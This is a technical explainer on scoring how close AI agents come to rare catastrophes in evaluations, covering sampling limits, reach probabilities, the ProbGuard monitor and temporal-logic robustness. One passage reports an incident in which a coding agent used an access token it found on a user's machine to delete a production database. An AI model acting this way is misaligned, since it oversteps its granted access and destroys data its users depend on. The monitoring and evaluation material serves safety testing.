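# Graded distance-to-catastrophe scores for discrete harms in agent evaluations

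## Why is a yes-or-no record of catastrophe not enough?

A graded distance-to-catastrophe score measures how close an AI system came to a particular disaster in one attempt at a task. Evaluators build such scores for all-or-nothing harms, such as deleting a production database (the live database on which a business runs) or making an unauthorised payment. These harms are rare in tests, so a yes-or-no record of them consists mostly of "no". People who test aircraft and cars in simulation have the same difficulty. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reports that they commonly score a simulated encounter by its miss distance, the gap between the vehicles at their closest approach. This lets them learn something even from encounters without a collision.

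Here, an agent is a language model or another controller that acts over many steps through tools or in an environment. A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete attempt by an agent, including all its states and actions. A discrete harm either happens in a run or does not, and the harm indicator records this as 1 or 0. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) define their failure indicator this way in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, as a function from an agent's full output to 0 or 1, and they list the deletion of important databases among the failures developers already know about. A graded score also assigns a number to a run or part of one, but it can take intermediate values to express how close the run came to the harm.

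Writing a harm indicator takes more decisions than its definition suggests. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work in project folders, gives each task a set of rules that define unsafe actions and checks every finished run against them. The indicator becomes 1 if a recorded state change, shell command or tool call breaks a rule. A language model then reads the run and can add violations that the rules missed, but it cannot cancel any that they caught. A run also counts as a violation if the agent only recommends an unsafe action, so a 1 does not always mean that the agent did damage.

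### The database migration

Take an agent whose job is to move a company's database to a new server. The discrete harm is that it destroys production data of which no usable backup exists. A route to that harm passes through four milestones, meaning intermediate states that an evaluator can check:

1. The agent holds credentials for the production database.
2. It has a live connection to production, and not just to a test copy.
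3. It has prepared a destructive command, and there is no usable backup.
4. It executes the command.

Execution is the harm itself, but a migration often requires credentials and a connection, so an agent can pass those two milestones while doing only its job.

In a similar incident in April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, in nine seconds (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*). The outage lasted more than 30 hours. According to Railway, which hosted the database, the agent found an access token on the user's machine with rights over the whole account and used it to delete a production volume (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Railway's API deleted volumes immediately and offered no undo, although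 its dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS's founder wrote that three months of reservations were gone, but two days after the incident he confirmed that the data had been recovered.

The harm indicator for that run is 1 if the harm is defined as "the agent deleted a production volume", but 0 if it is defined as in the migration example, because the data turned out to be recoverable. On the day itself, most observers would have recorded a 1. An evaluator therefore has to settle the wording before the test and build the test environment so that someone can check whether there was a usable backup.

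### Why rare harms matter

A harm can be too rare to show up in testing and still happen often in real use, because people use these systems so much. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, calculate in a footnote that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce an average of one harmful output a day. (The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.) Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply the same reasoning to agents. If a billion people run agents continuously, a failure with a probability of one in a billion will still occur many times. Developers may never have seen such a failure before release, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note about language models in general in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language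 Models*.

Direct evidence shows that small tests can miss these events. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. These percentages don't carry over to agents, because they come from individual answers by small models. But an agent built on a language model also samples its actions many times in a run, so an evaluator who watches it do a task once sees only one sample from a wide distribution.

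### What plain sampling costs

Suppose the migration agent destroys data in 5 of every 10,000 runs, and an evaluator who does not know this simulates 1,000 migrations. The evaluator's estimate of the rate will be either zero or at least double the true figure. The chance that no run destroys data, giving an estimate of zero, is $(1-0.0005)^{1000} \approx 0.61$. There is about a 30% chance that exactly one run does, giving an estimate of 10 in 10,000, and about a 9% chance that two or more do, giving an estimate at least four times the true rate.

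The method here is plain Monte Carlo sampling: do $N$ independent runs, add up the harm indicators and divide by $N$. The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability $p$. The trouble is its spread. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give the relative error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by $p$:

$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

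For the thousand migrations, the relative error is about 1.41, or 141%. By the same formula, a relative error of $\delta$ requires $N \approx 1/(p\delta^2)$ runs. An error of 10% therefore requires about $1/(0.0005 \times 0.01) = 200{,}000$ runs, or nearly four years of machine time at ten minutes a run. Since $Np$ is the expected number of harms in the test, a 10% error requires about a hundred catastrophes, however rare they are. If the probability of harm is one in a billion, that takes a hundred billion runs.

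Relative error matters here because an estimate of zero looks excellent in absolute terms, missing the true rate by only 0.0005, but is off by 100% in relative terms. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) counts an estimate of zero as a substantial error for this reason, even though zero is the most likely estimate when $p$ is tiny.

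One major advantage of plain sampling is that its accuracy depends only on $p$ and $N$, regardless of the shape of the failure region or the number of dimensions, as Beck and Zuev point out. The evaluator therefore doesn't need a theory of how the harm happens. A graded score always includes such a theory, even if only in the choice of milestones, and that theory can be wrong.

A record with no catastrophes still puts an upper bound on their probability. By the rule of three, if a harm has occurred in none of $n$ independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$. Setting the chance of no harm in $n$ trials to 5%, $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, gives $p \approx -\ln(0.05)/n$, and $-\ln(0.05)$ is almost exactly 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the formula to Hanley, recommends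 it for $n$ above 30, and was addressed to surgeons who were reporting zero deaths in a series of operations. After 1,000 clean migrations the bound is 30 in 10,000, six times the agent's real rate of 5 in 10,000. Lowering the bound to that rate takes 6,000 clean runs, which an agent with that rate will manage only one time in twenty. The bound also holds only for tasks like those in the test, so a thousand migrations with a working backup job give no bound on what happens when the job has failed.

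A result of zero harms in a thousand trials is also weak evidence of safety. A perfectly safe agent produces that result every time and the agent in the example produces it 61% of the time, so it should shift an evaluator's odds between the two by a factor of only about 1.65. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any fixed scoring rule and any cap on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a zero-harm result cannot be informative evidence of safety, however diverse the prompts. Changing the scoring rule can help. The paper notes that a stricter judge that also flags borderline cases counts a more frequent event, which can make a category of harm measurable again. An evaluator who counts prepared destructive commands as well as executed ones is doing the same thing, but has then measured the rate of a different event and still has to connect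 it to the rate of destroyed databases.

### Why a search fails as well

Some evaluators want one concrete run in which the agent destroys the data, rather than a probability, so that somebody can study it and fix the cause. They can vary the wording of the task, the credentials available in the environment, the state of the backup job and the random seed. But if the first 1,000 runs are harmless, the harm indicator is 0 for all of them, and the evaluators have no basis for preferring one variation to another for the next run. Corso and colleagues describe random search as the naive approach and warn that it can be inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare. If harm occurs in 5 of every 10,000 runs, random search takes 2,000 runs on average to find the first case. At a rate of one in a million, it takes a million. A more sophisticated optimiser does no better with the indicator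 alone, because it relies on differences between scores and all the scores are the same.

Suppose the evaluator also logged the milestones and found that, of the 1,000 harmless runs, 400 connected to production, and in 2 of those the agent prepared a destructive command while no backup existed. Those two runs are the obvious place to continue the search. The evaluator can keep the broken backup job, restart from the moment before the command and change what the agent sees next. Corso and colleagues call a number that guides the search in this way a cost function. It measures the level of safety over the whole run and biases the search towards less safe runs. For aircraft, the miss distance can serve as this number, but a deletion has no miss distance. Yang and colleagues use deletion as an example of a harm that is clearly defined but has no natural score for progress towards it. They use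 the yes-or-no indicator alone to define the event and a separate signal to steer the search. That signal only needs to tend to rise as the event becomes more likely.

### Three uses of a graded score

Evaluators can use graded scores to guide a search, estimate a probability, or report risk and compare agents, for instance in a table of models or a decision about release. Estimation methods such as splitting copy promising partial runs and adjust their weights to keep the estimate correct, so they need a score to decide which runs are promising. Corso and colleagues treat search and estimation as separate tasks, and Dorman and colleagues similarly distinguish estimating rare events from exploring them.

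Binary records compare agents poorly, which makes a graded score tempting. If one migration agent causes harm in 5 of every 10,000 runs, another causes harm twice as often, and each is tested on 1,000 runs, the more dangerous agent shows more harms in only about 47% of comparisons. The two tie in about 35%, usually at zero each, and the safer agent looks worse in about 18%. Angell and colleagues saw a similar tie in their data. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied at 1.6%; with 10,000 answers per request, the figures were 74.0% and 63.9%.

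The harm a bad score does depends on how it is used. In a search, it wastes runs, but any failure found is real because the harm indicator confirms it. In estimation, the final count still uses the indicator, and a poor score usually makes the estimate vary widely between repetitions. A report may give the score without any harm indicator. If an agent's average score falls from 0.4 to 0.3, readers will assume the agent is safer, but whether it is depends entirely on how the score relates to the harm.

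### Closeness and severity

Closeness to a harm is different from severity, though evaluators often score both on a scale from 0 to 1. The exact measure of closeness is the reach probability, which is the chance that one named harm will happen later in the run, given the present state and the agent under test. A severity grade rates how bad the run's conduct or result was.

The severity of a run's result can differ greatly from how close the run came to catastrophe. Suppose that in one migration, the agent deletes the production database while a tested backup from an hour earlier sits on another server. Customers lose service for an afternoon and the company loses an hour of orders. In another migration, the agent prepares the same command with no backup anywhere, but a network fault drops the connection before the command is sent, and nobody notices. The first run deserves the higher severity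 grade for its result, but the second came closer to irreversible loss. PocketOS's 30-hour outage is like the first run because it did serious damage but has a harm indicator of 0 for unrecoverable data.

Severity also varies among runs in which the harm did happen. The indicator is 1 whether the lost database held records for ten customers or ten million. *SABER* first determines whether a run committed a violation, then sorts the violating runs by how they ended, into harmful completions, late refusals and accidental harms. A reader could easily mistake a severity rating for a probability. The judge model that Angell and colleagues used rates the harmfulness of each answer as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the experimenters count 0.75 and above as harmful. A rating of 0.5 means that the answer was moderately harmful, not that the model had a 50% chance of giving a fully harmful one.

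## What would an ideal score measure?

An ideal score would be the reach probability, the chance that the harm will happen later in the run. Write it $h(s)$, where $s$ is the present state. The state includes everything that can affect what happens next: the agent's conversation so far, the files and credentials within its reach, the condition of the backup job and the number of steps left. Once the harm has happened, $h$ is 1, and once the run has ended safely, $h$ is 0. In every other state it obeys a recursion:

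$$h(s)=\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,h(s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$ when this agent acts in state $s$. The chance of harm from the present state is the average of the chances from the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. *Extending Transition Path Theory* (2020) derives the equation from the law of total probability and the Markov property, the assumption that the future depends on the past only through the present state. An agent with a memory can satisfy that assumption if its whole conversation counts as part of the state, but then two runs rarely share a state, which makes $h$ hard to learn from data.

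If an agent checks a status page forever, its run never ends and the recursion reduces to $h = h$, which any number satisfies. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) therefore takes the smallest non-negative solution, which is correctly 0 for this agent.

Researchers who simulate rare events in physics and chemistry call this quantity the committor. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a process reaches one region before another, and lists "splitting probability" and $p_{\text{fold}}$ as older names. In reinforcement learning it is a value function, meaning the total reward that an agent with a fixed way of acting can expect from a given state. If entering the harm earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the expected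 total equals the probability of harm. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) sets up the problem this way, and *A semigroup method for high dimensional committor functions based on neural network* (2020) matches the two fields' terms one by one. An evaluator can therefore use estimation methods from both fields.

### The migration in numbers

In a hypothetical version of the migration task, the agent does most of its work on a test copy, so few runs touch production. It obtains production credentials in 20% of runs. If it has them, it connects to production 5% of the time. Once connected, it prepares a destructive command with no usable backup 10% of the time, and it executes a prepared command half the time. A run that misses any milestone ends safely.

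The recursion computes $h$ backwards from the harm. With the command prepared, $h = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. With only a connection, $h = 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. With only credentials, $h = 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$. At the start, $h = 0.2 \times 0.0025 = 0.0005$, or 5 in 10,000.

| State of the run | Fraction of milestones passed | $h$ | $-\log_{10} h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.0005 | 3.30 |
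| Holds credentials | 1/4 | 0.0025 | 2.60 |
| Connected to production | 1/2 | 0.05 | 1.30 |
| Command prepared, no backup | 3/4 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Command executed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fraction of milestones passed is the obvious score for someone who has only a checklist. It puts the states in the right order, but its steps are equal even though the risk rises by factors of 5, 20, 10 and, at execution, 2. Adding up scores over many runs makes this worse. Two hundred runs that have just obtained credentials have the same expected number of lost databases as one run with a prepared command, 0.5, but their milestone fractions add up to 50, compared with 0.75 for the single run.

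The factors also show which events are more common in harmful runs. Among runs that hold credentials, 5% go on to connect to production, but every run that ends in a lost database does, which is 20 times the rate. In general, looking only at runs that end in harm multiplies the probability of each step from $s$ to $s'$ by $h(s')/h(s)$. Du and colleagues use the continuous version of this rule, adding a push along the gradient of $\log h$ that turns ordinary simulated paths into paths that reach the rare event.

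### Why the logarithm behaves like a distance

The probabilities of passing successive milestones multiply, so their logarithms add. On the logarithmic scale in the table's last column, one unit is a factor of ten in probability. The start is 3.30 units from the harm. Obtaining credentials covers 0.70 of that, connecting 1.30, preparing the command 1.00 and executing it 0.30. The fraction of milestones passed would be a perfect score on this scale if every milestone were equally hard to pass. With four milestones and a total probability of 0.0005, that means a chance of about 15% each. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) reports that in simulation, too, levels spaced by geometry alone are far from optimal, and that placing them by the probability of reaching the target is better.

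A distance also has to satisfy the triangle inequality, so that a detour is never shorter than the direct way. Minus the logarithm of the reach probability, $-\log h$, satisfies it because passing through some intermediate state $k$ is only one way to get to the harm. The chance of harm from $s$ is therefore at least the chance of getting from $s$ to $k$ times the chance of harm from $k$, and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the inequality. *A metric on directed graphs and Markov chains based on hitting probabilities* (Boyd, Fraiman and colleagues, 2020) proves a closely related inequality and builds a true metric from it, for systems in which every state can eventually lead to every other. That metric has to be the same in both directions, so the paper rescales the probabilities by how often the system visits each state in the long run. An agent cannot return from an unrecoverable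 deletion, so for an agent $-\log h$ is a one-way distance, and it is infinite for a run that has ended safely.

This distance depends on how likely the agent is to cause the harm, not on how many steps that would take. An agent connected to production may be one command away from deleting everything, but if it rarely sends such commands, it is still far from the harm. Boyd and colleagues stress that their metric is also insensitive to the length of the walk.

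Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, give another reason to read the logarithm as a distance. They consider a sequence of random processes, numbered by $n$, in which the event becomes exponentially rarer as $n$ grows. They assume that $-\frac{1}{n}\log h$ converges to a limit, which measures how far the process must depart from its normal behavior to reach the event, along the path that departs least. A language-model agent has no obvious $n$ to increase, so the result applies here more as an analogy than as a theorem.

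The logarithm is better for steering a search, but $h$ is better for adding up risk, because the average of $h$ over a set of unfinished runs is the expected share that will end in harm. The average of $-\log h$ has no such meaning, and it is infinite if any run has ended safely, since $h$ is then 0.

### The circularity

Anyone who knows $h$ at the start of the migration already has the answer the test was supposed to find. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (Lucente, Rolland and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about its splitting algorithm. The best possible score for that algorithm is the committor, but the committor "contains the information one wishes to compute".

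The circularity is less severe close to the harm. Suppose an evaluator can save the whole environment at some state, restart the agent from there many times and count how many continuations end in harm. Estimating $h$ with a relative error of 10% takes 100 continuations when the command is prepared, 1,900 with only a connection, 39,900 with only credentials, and about 200,000 from the start. So the evaluator can measure $h$ with few continuations where it is large, provided that some run has reached such a state and the environment can be restored.

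For the states further away, temporal-difference learning can estimate $h$ without complete runs. It takes short pieces of runs and looks for values of $h$ that satisfy the recursion on those pieces, so that the estimate for each state agrees with the estimates for the states that followed it. Cheng and Weare (2024) prove in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* that, in their setting, the data plain sampling needs can grow exponentially with the number of states, while temporal-difference learning reaches the same relative accuracy with an amount that grows only polynomially. The proof covers systems with a finite number of states, in which neighbouring states lead to one another reasonably often and the short pieces start from every state. An evaluator of the migration agent would therefore need pieces that begin with a live production connection,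 and someone would have to create those situations deliberately.

Lucente and colleagues address this circularity by iterating. They learn a rough committor from a few observed events, use it to steer the simulation, and could then learn a better one from the new data. A rough committor is safe to use for steering because the splitting estimate stays unbiased with an imperfect score, under mild conditions, as *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities* (Bréhier and Lelièvre, 2018) explains. This guarantee does not apply if the rough score itself is reported as the risk.

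### Another agent has another $h$

The recursion contains $P(s' \mid s)$, which depends on how the agent acts. Suppose a second migration agent matches the first up to the third milestone, but then asks the user for confirmation and executes the prepared command only 1% of the time. Its $h$ in that state is 0.01 instead of 0.5, although the command and the missing backup are the same. At the start, its $h$ is 1 in 100,000. An evaluator who scores both agents with the first agent's $h$ values will overstate the second agent's danger by a factor of 50. The same problem can arise when a developer updates the model, rewrites its instructions or gives it a new tool.

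*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) separates the agent's contribution from the situation's. It defines the probability that a given agent ever reaches an unsafe state, and the minimum of that probability over all possible ways of acting. If even the minimum is high, the state is close to irrecoverable. A prepared command has a minimum of zero, because an agent could delete the draft. Its $h$ of 0.5 comes entirely from the first agent's habits. A score meant to compare agents has to capture those habits, which a fixed list of dangerous states can't do.

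### Learning from weaker agents

Training a failure predictor requires examples of failure, which can be rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) studied a simulated humanoid trained to stay on its feet. They wanted to predict its chance of falling from the starting conditions alone. That chance is $h$ at the beginning of a run. The typical agent trained for fewer than 300,000 attempts and then fell about once in 110,000, so fitting a predictor to the finished agent's own falls would have taken more attempts than the training had.

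So they used earlier versions of the same agent, saved during training, which fell much more often. They trained a neural network on these versions' runs to predict whether an agent would fall, given its starting position and version, and then used it to predict falls by the final version. To search for failures, they drew a batch of random starting positions, ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. The median search took 33 attempts instead of 110,000. In a driving simulator, where failure meant hitting a wall, it took 5 instead of 1,000.

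The method assumes that weak and strong versions of the agent fail in related ways. If they do, the predictor can work even when it is badly wrong about the overall level of risk. For example, overstating every probability by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of starting positions, so it doesn't affect the search. The factor also cancels out when Uesato and colleagues use the predictor to estimate failure rates, but it wouldn't cancel out in a published risk score. A simpler method, rerunning the starting positions that had caused falls during training, found no failures for one of the humanoid agents. Uesato and colleagues explain that an agent may learn to handle the particular cases it trained on while other failures remain.

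### ProbGuard

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, apply the reach probability to agents as they run, including agents built on language models. They revised the work in 2026. Their monitor needs an expert to define the unsafe states and to choose predicates, basic conditions that are true or false in each state. For a household robot the rule might be that it must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are then "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "ten minutes have passed". The monitor works as follows:

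1. It turns each detailed state into a list of true and false values, one for each predicate. Three predicates give at most eight abstract states, and the expert rules out impossible combinations.
2. It collects complete runs, counts how often each abstract state follows each other one, and converts the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain. In the stove example, 31 of the 184 recorded steps from "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of about 17%.
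3. During a new run it looks up the current abstract state and uses the chain to compute the probability of never reaching an unsafe state. This is $1-h$ for the learned chain.
4. If that probability falls below a chosen threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. A threshold of 0.9 means that it acts when the estimated $h$ exceeds 0.1.

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system made of neural networks and hand-written rules, with 30 recorded runs per scenario. The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and the average warning came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, with less than a second's notice in three scenarios. The false-alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7, where the longest average warning was 38.66 seconds. Wang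 and Wei attribute the false alarms mainly to the strictness of the higher thresholds and partly to errors in the learned chain. If the estimates were true reach probabilities, more than half of the first alarms at the 0.5 threshold would precede a violation. The false-alarm test can't check that, because it used only runs that ended safely.

In the household tests, without a monitor, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of tasks and completed 59.4%. When the monitor stopped the agent at a threshold of 0.9, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6%, but completion fell to 10.4%. Adding a warning to the prompt at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1% and completion to 47.7%. These results are good evidence that the estimates are useful for harms that occur in four runs out of ten, but they provide little evidence about harms that are thousands of times rarer.

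Thirty runs of the migration agent show why, because there is a 74% chance that none connects to production, which would leave the chain with no data on anything after that point. Plain counting would then put $h$ at zero. For household tasks, ProbGuard avoids such zeros by adding one imaginary observation to every possible transition. If six of the thirty migration runs obtain credentials and none goes further, the same method estimates $h$ at $\frac{7}{32}\times\frac{1}{8}\times\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2}\approx 0.007$. This is about 14 times the true value, and the last two factors come entirely from the imaginary observations. Wang and Wei also calculate that certifying the learned chains to within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving and between 530 and about 100,000 for household tasks. That margin would be too wide for the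 migration agent, because 0.1 is 200 times the probability of losing the database.

More data would not fix a poor choice of predicates. Suppose that in half the migration runs with a prepared command, the agent wrongly believes a backup exists and executes the command 90% of the time. In the other half, the agent has just read that the backup job failed and executes the command 10% of the time. The average is still 0.5, so a monitor without a predicate for what the agent has read will assign 0.5 to both kinds of run, too low for the first and too high for the second. Wang and Wei acknowledge that an incomplete or coarse abstraction can break the Markov assumption, and that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover this error.

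### Prediction and prevention

Even an accurate predictor may not help prevent failures. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict, during a run, whether another agent would fail at its task. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, it assigned the higher risk to the failing one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, this cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5% at best. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost between zero and four percentage points.

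The explanation is that an intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also spoil one that would have succeeded. If $p$ is the failure rate without intervention, $r$ the share of failing runs that it rescues and $d$ the share of successful runs that it spoils, the success rate changes by

$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

so intervention helps only when $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, which puts the break-even failure rate at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a small gain, and in the full test the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%. Better prediction would not have changed the picture much. On the question-answering benchmark, the researchers calculated that stepping in only on runs that were going to fail would have gained just 4 to 8 percentage points.

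These were ordinary task failures, which are about as bad as a spoiled success. Losing a database is far worse than a failed migration. If the harm is $K$ times as bad as a spoiled run, stepping in at a state with reach probability $h$ is worthwhile when $K\,h\,r > (1-h)\,d$. Using the pilot's values of $r$ and $d$ as an illustration, $K$ has to exceed about 5 once the command is prepared, but about 1,900 when the agent has only obtained credentials. A company might still choose to step in at the credentials stage to protect its only copy of customer records, but it would then spoil more than half of the harmless migrations that reach that stage. An evaluator who knew only that the run had passed one of four milestones could not have calculated the threshold.

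Intervening on the agent also changes $h$. ProbGuard learns its chain from runs without a monitor, so its $h$ describes an agent that runs uninterrupted. Once the monitor adds warnings to the prompt, the agent and monitor together have a different $h$, and measuring it takes new runs with the monitor on.

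## How does temporal logic turn a safety rule into a number?

The reach probability is specific to one agent, and estimating it takes many runs of that agent. An evaluator can use temporal logic to compute a score from a written rule and a single run. This score, called robustness, is positive if the run satisfied the rule and negative if it violated the rule, and its size is the margin by which it did so. Engineers use robustness mainly to test simulated machines such as cars and aircraft, whose speeds and temperatures vary continuously.

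Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. Its basic parts are predicates that compare a quantity with a limit, such as "speed is at most 120". The words "and", "or" and "not" combine predicates, and three other words specify timing. "Always" means a condition holds at every moment, "eventually" means it holds at at least one moment, and "until" means one condition holds up to a moment when another is true. Each of these three can be limited to a time window, as in "always during the first 20 seconds".

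Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. Its exposure is the money it has sent out that no manager has approved yet, in thousands of dollars, and the rule is that exposure must always stay at or below 100. In one run, the six readings are 40, 70, 92, 85, 60 and 50, so the margins below the limit are 60, 30, 8, 15, 40 and 50. Because "always" requires every reading to meet the limit, the run's robustness is the smallest margin, 8.

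The full set of rules uses margins, minimums, maximums and a change of sign. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard version. Here $\rho(\varphi,t)$ is the robustness of rule $\varphi$ at time $t$:

| Rule | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| $x$ is at most $c$ | $c-x(t)$ |
| $x$ is at least $c$ | $x(t)-c$ |
| not $\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi,t)$ |
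| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | $\min(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t))$ |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | $\max(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t))$ |
| always $\varphi$ | the smallest $\rho(\varphi,s)$ over all times $s$ in the window |
| eventually $\varphi$ | the largest $\rho(\varphi,s)$ over all times $s$ in the window |
| $\varphi$ until $\psi$ | the largest value, over all $s$ in the window, of $\min\left(\rho(\psi,s),\,\min_{t\le r\le s}\rho(\varphi,r)\right)$ |

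Suppose an "until" rule requires exposure to stay at or below 100 until the company has set aside a reserve of at least 20, and the reserve readings in the same run are 0, 0, 5, 25, 25 and 25. The value at each moment is the lower of the reserve's margin at that moment and the smallest exposure margin so far. The first three values are −20, −20 and −15 because the reserve is too small. The last three are all 5 because the reserve is 5 above its requirement and exposure has stayed at least 8 below its limit. The rule's robustness is the highest of the six values, which is 5.

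Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, credit this kind of robustness to Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas (2009), and its extension to timing to Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler (2010). If robustness is positive, the run keeps the rule, and if it is negative, the run breaks it. Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, cite Fainekos and Pappas for this guarantee. It holds because each operation treats positive numbers as true and negative numbers as false. For two nonzero numbers, "and" takes the smaller, which is positive only when both are, and "or" takes the larger, which is positive when at least one is.

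The guarantee doesn't cover a robustness of exactly zero. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (Renganathan, 2026) gives the example of the predicate "$x$ is at least 5" when $x$ equals 5. The predicate is true and its negation is false, but both have a robustness of zero. Similarly, a payments run that peaks at exactly 100 keeps its rule but has a robustness of zero, so an evaluator has to check the rule itself to know that the run kept it.

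### The choice of units

Suppose the rule also says that no payment may wait more than 2 hours for approval. The longest wait in the run was 1.5 hours. The margins are 8 for exposure and 0.5 for delay, so the robustness of the whole rule is 0.5. If the evaluator had recorded delay in minutes, the delay margin would be 30 and the robustness would be 8, even though the run and the rule are the same.

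The choice of time unit can also reverse a ranking. In another run, exposure peaks at 99 and the longest wait is one hour, which gives a robustness of 1 in either unit. The original run's robustness is 0.5 in hours and 8 in minutes, so it ranks as closer to breaking the rule than the new run if time is measured in hours, but further from breaking it if time is measured in minutes.

One way to remove the units is to divide each margin by its limit. The original run then has margins of 0.08 and 0.25, and the new one has 0.01 and 0.5, so the new run came closer to breaking a limit. But this treats 1% of the exposure limit as equal to 1% of the delay limit. Whether that is reasonable depends on how breaking each limit would affect the company, which the logic does not measure.

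The same problem affects searches for failures. Akazaki, Kumazawa and Hasuo (2017), in *Causality-Aided Falsification*, discuss a simulated car that must keep its speed below 120 and its engine rotation below 4,780. Speed ranges from 0 to about 120 and rotation from 0 to about 4,800, so the speed margin is usually by far the smaller number. They therefore expect a conventional search to try only to break the speed limit, even if the engine limit is easier to break. They note that the 2009 definition lets an engineer choose how to measure distance, including by rescaling it, but that choosing well takes expert knowledge of the system.

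### What the minimum hides

Even with sensible units, a minimum reflects only one condition. With delay in hours, the payments run scores 0.5 whether exposure peaked at 50 or at 99. Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019) point out in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* that the same thing happens over time. A run that nearly breaks a rule twice has the same robustness as one that nearly breaks it once by the same margin, because "always" keeps only the lowest point.

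Taking the maximum also hides how many conditions have been met, which matters for catastrophes that need several things to go wrong at once. Akazaki and Hasuo's later work with Kumazawa gives an example with four waves, where failure means that all four peak together. The safety rule requires at least one wave to be below 0.99 at every moment. If three waves are at 1 and the last is at 0, the margins are −0.01 three times and 0.99 once, so the maximum is 0.99. If only one wave is at 1 and the others are at 0, the maximum is still 0.99, even though one of the four conditions for failure is met instead of three.

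The wording of a rule can change its score without changing its meaning. Suppose the payments agent's exposure limit is 100 when the company's bank balance is at least 500, and 90 otherwise. One engineer could write this as "either the balance is at least 500 and exposure is at most 100, or the balance is below 500 and exposure is at most 90". Another could write two if-then rules, one for each limit, joined by "and". With a balance of 501 and an exposure of 50, the "either/or" version has a robustness of 1, because a drop of 1 in the balance would switch to the other limit. The if-then version has a robustness of 40. Eddeland and colleagues found this difference when translating engineers' block diagrams into temporal logic. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula, not just from equivalent ones.

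### Searching for a run that breaks the rule

The main use of robustness is falsification, a search for a run that breaks the rule. It works as a loop:

1. Choose the inputs, such as a car's throttle and brake settings over time.
2. Simulate the system and record what it does.
3. Compute the robustness of that run.
4. Stop if it is negative. Otherwise, use the scores so far to choose inputs that should lower it, and simulate again.

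Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate the loop with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. When the driver released the throttle partway through, the car peaked at 119.6 within the window, a robustness of about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reached 120.2, a robustness of about −0.2, and this violation ended the search. The loop needs only the system's inputs and outputs. A search that finds no violation does not prove that the system is safe, because the optimiser may have missed the inputs that cause one.

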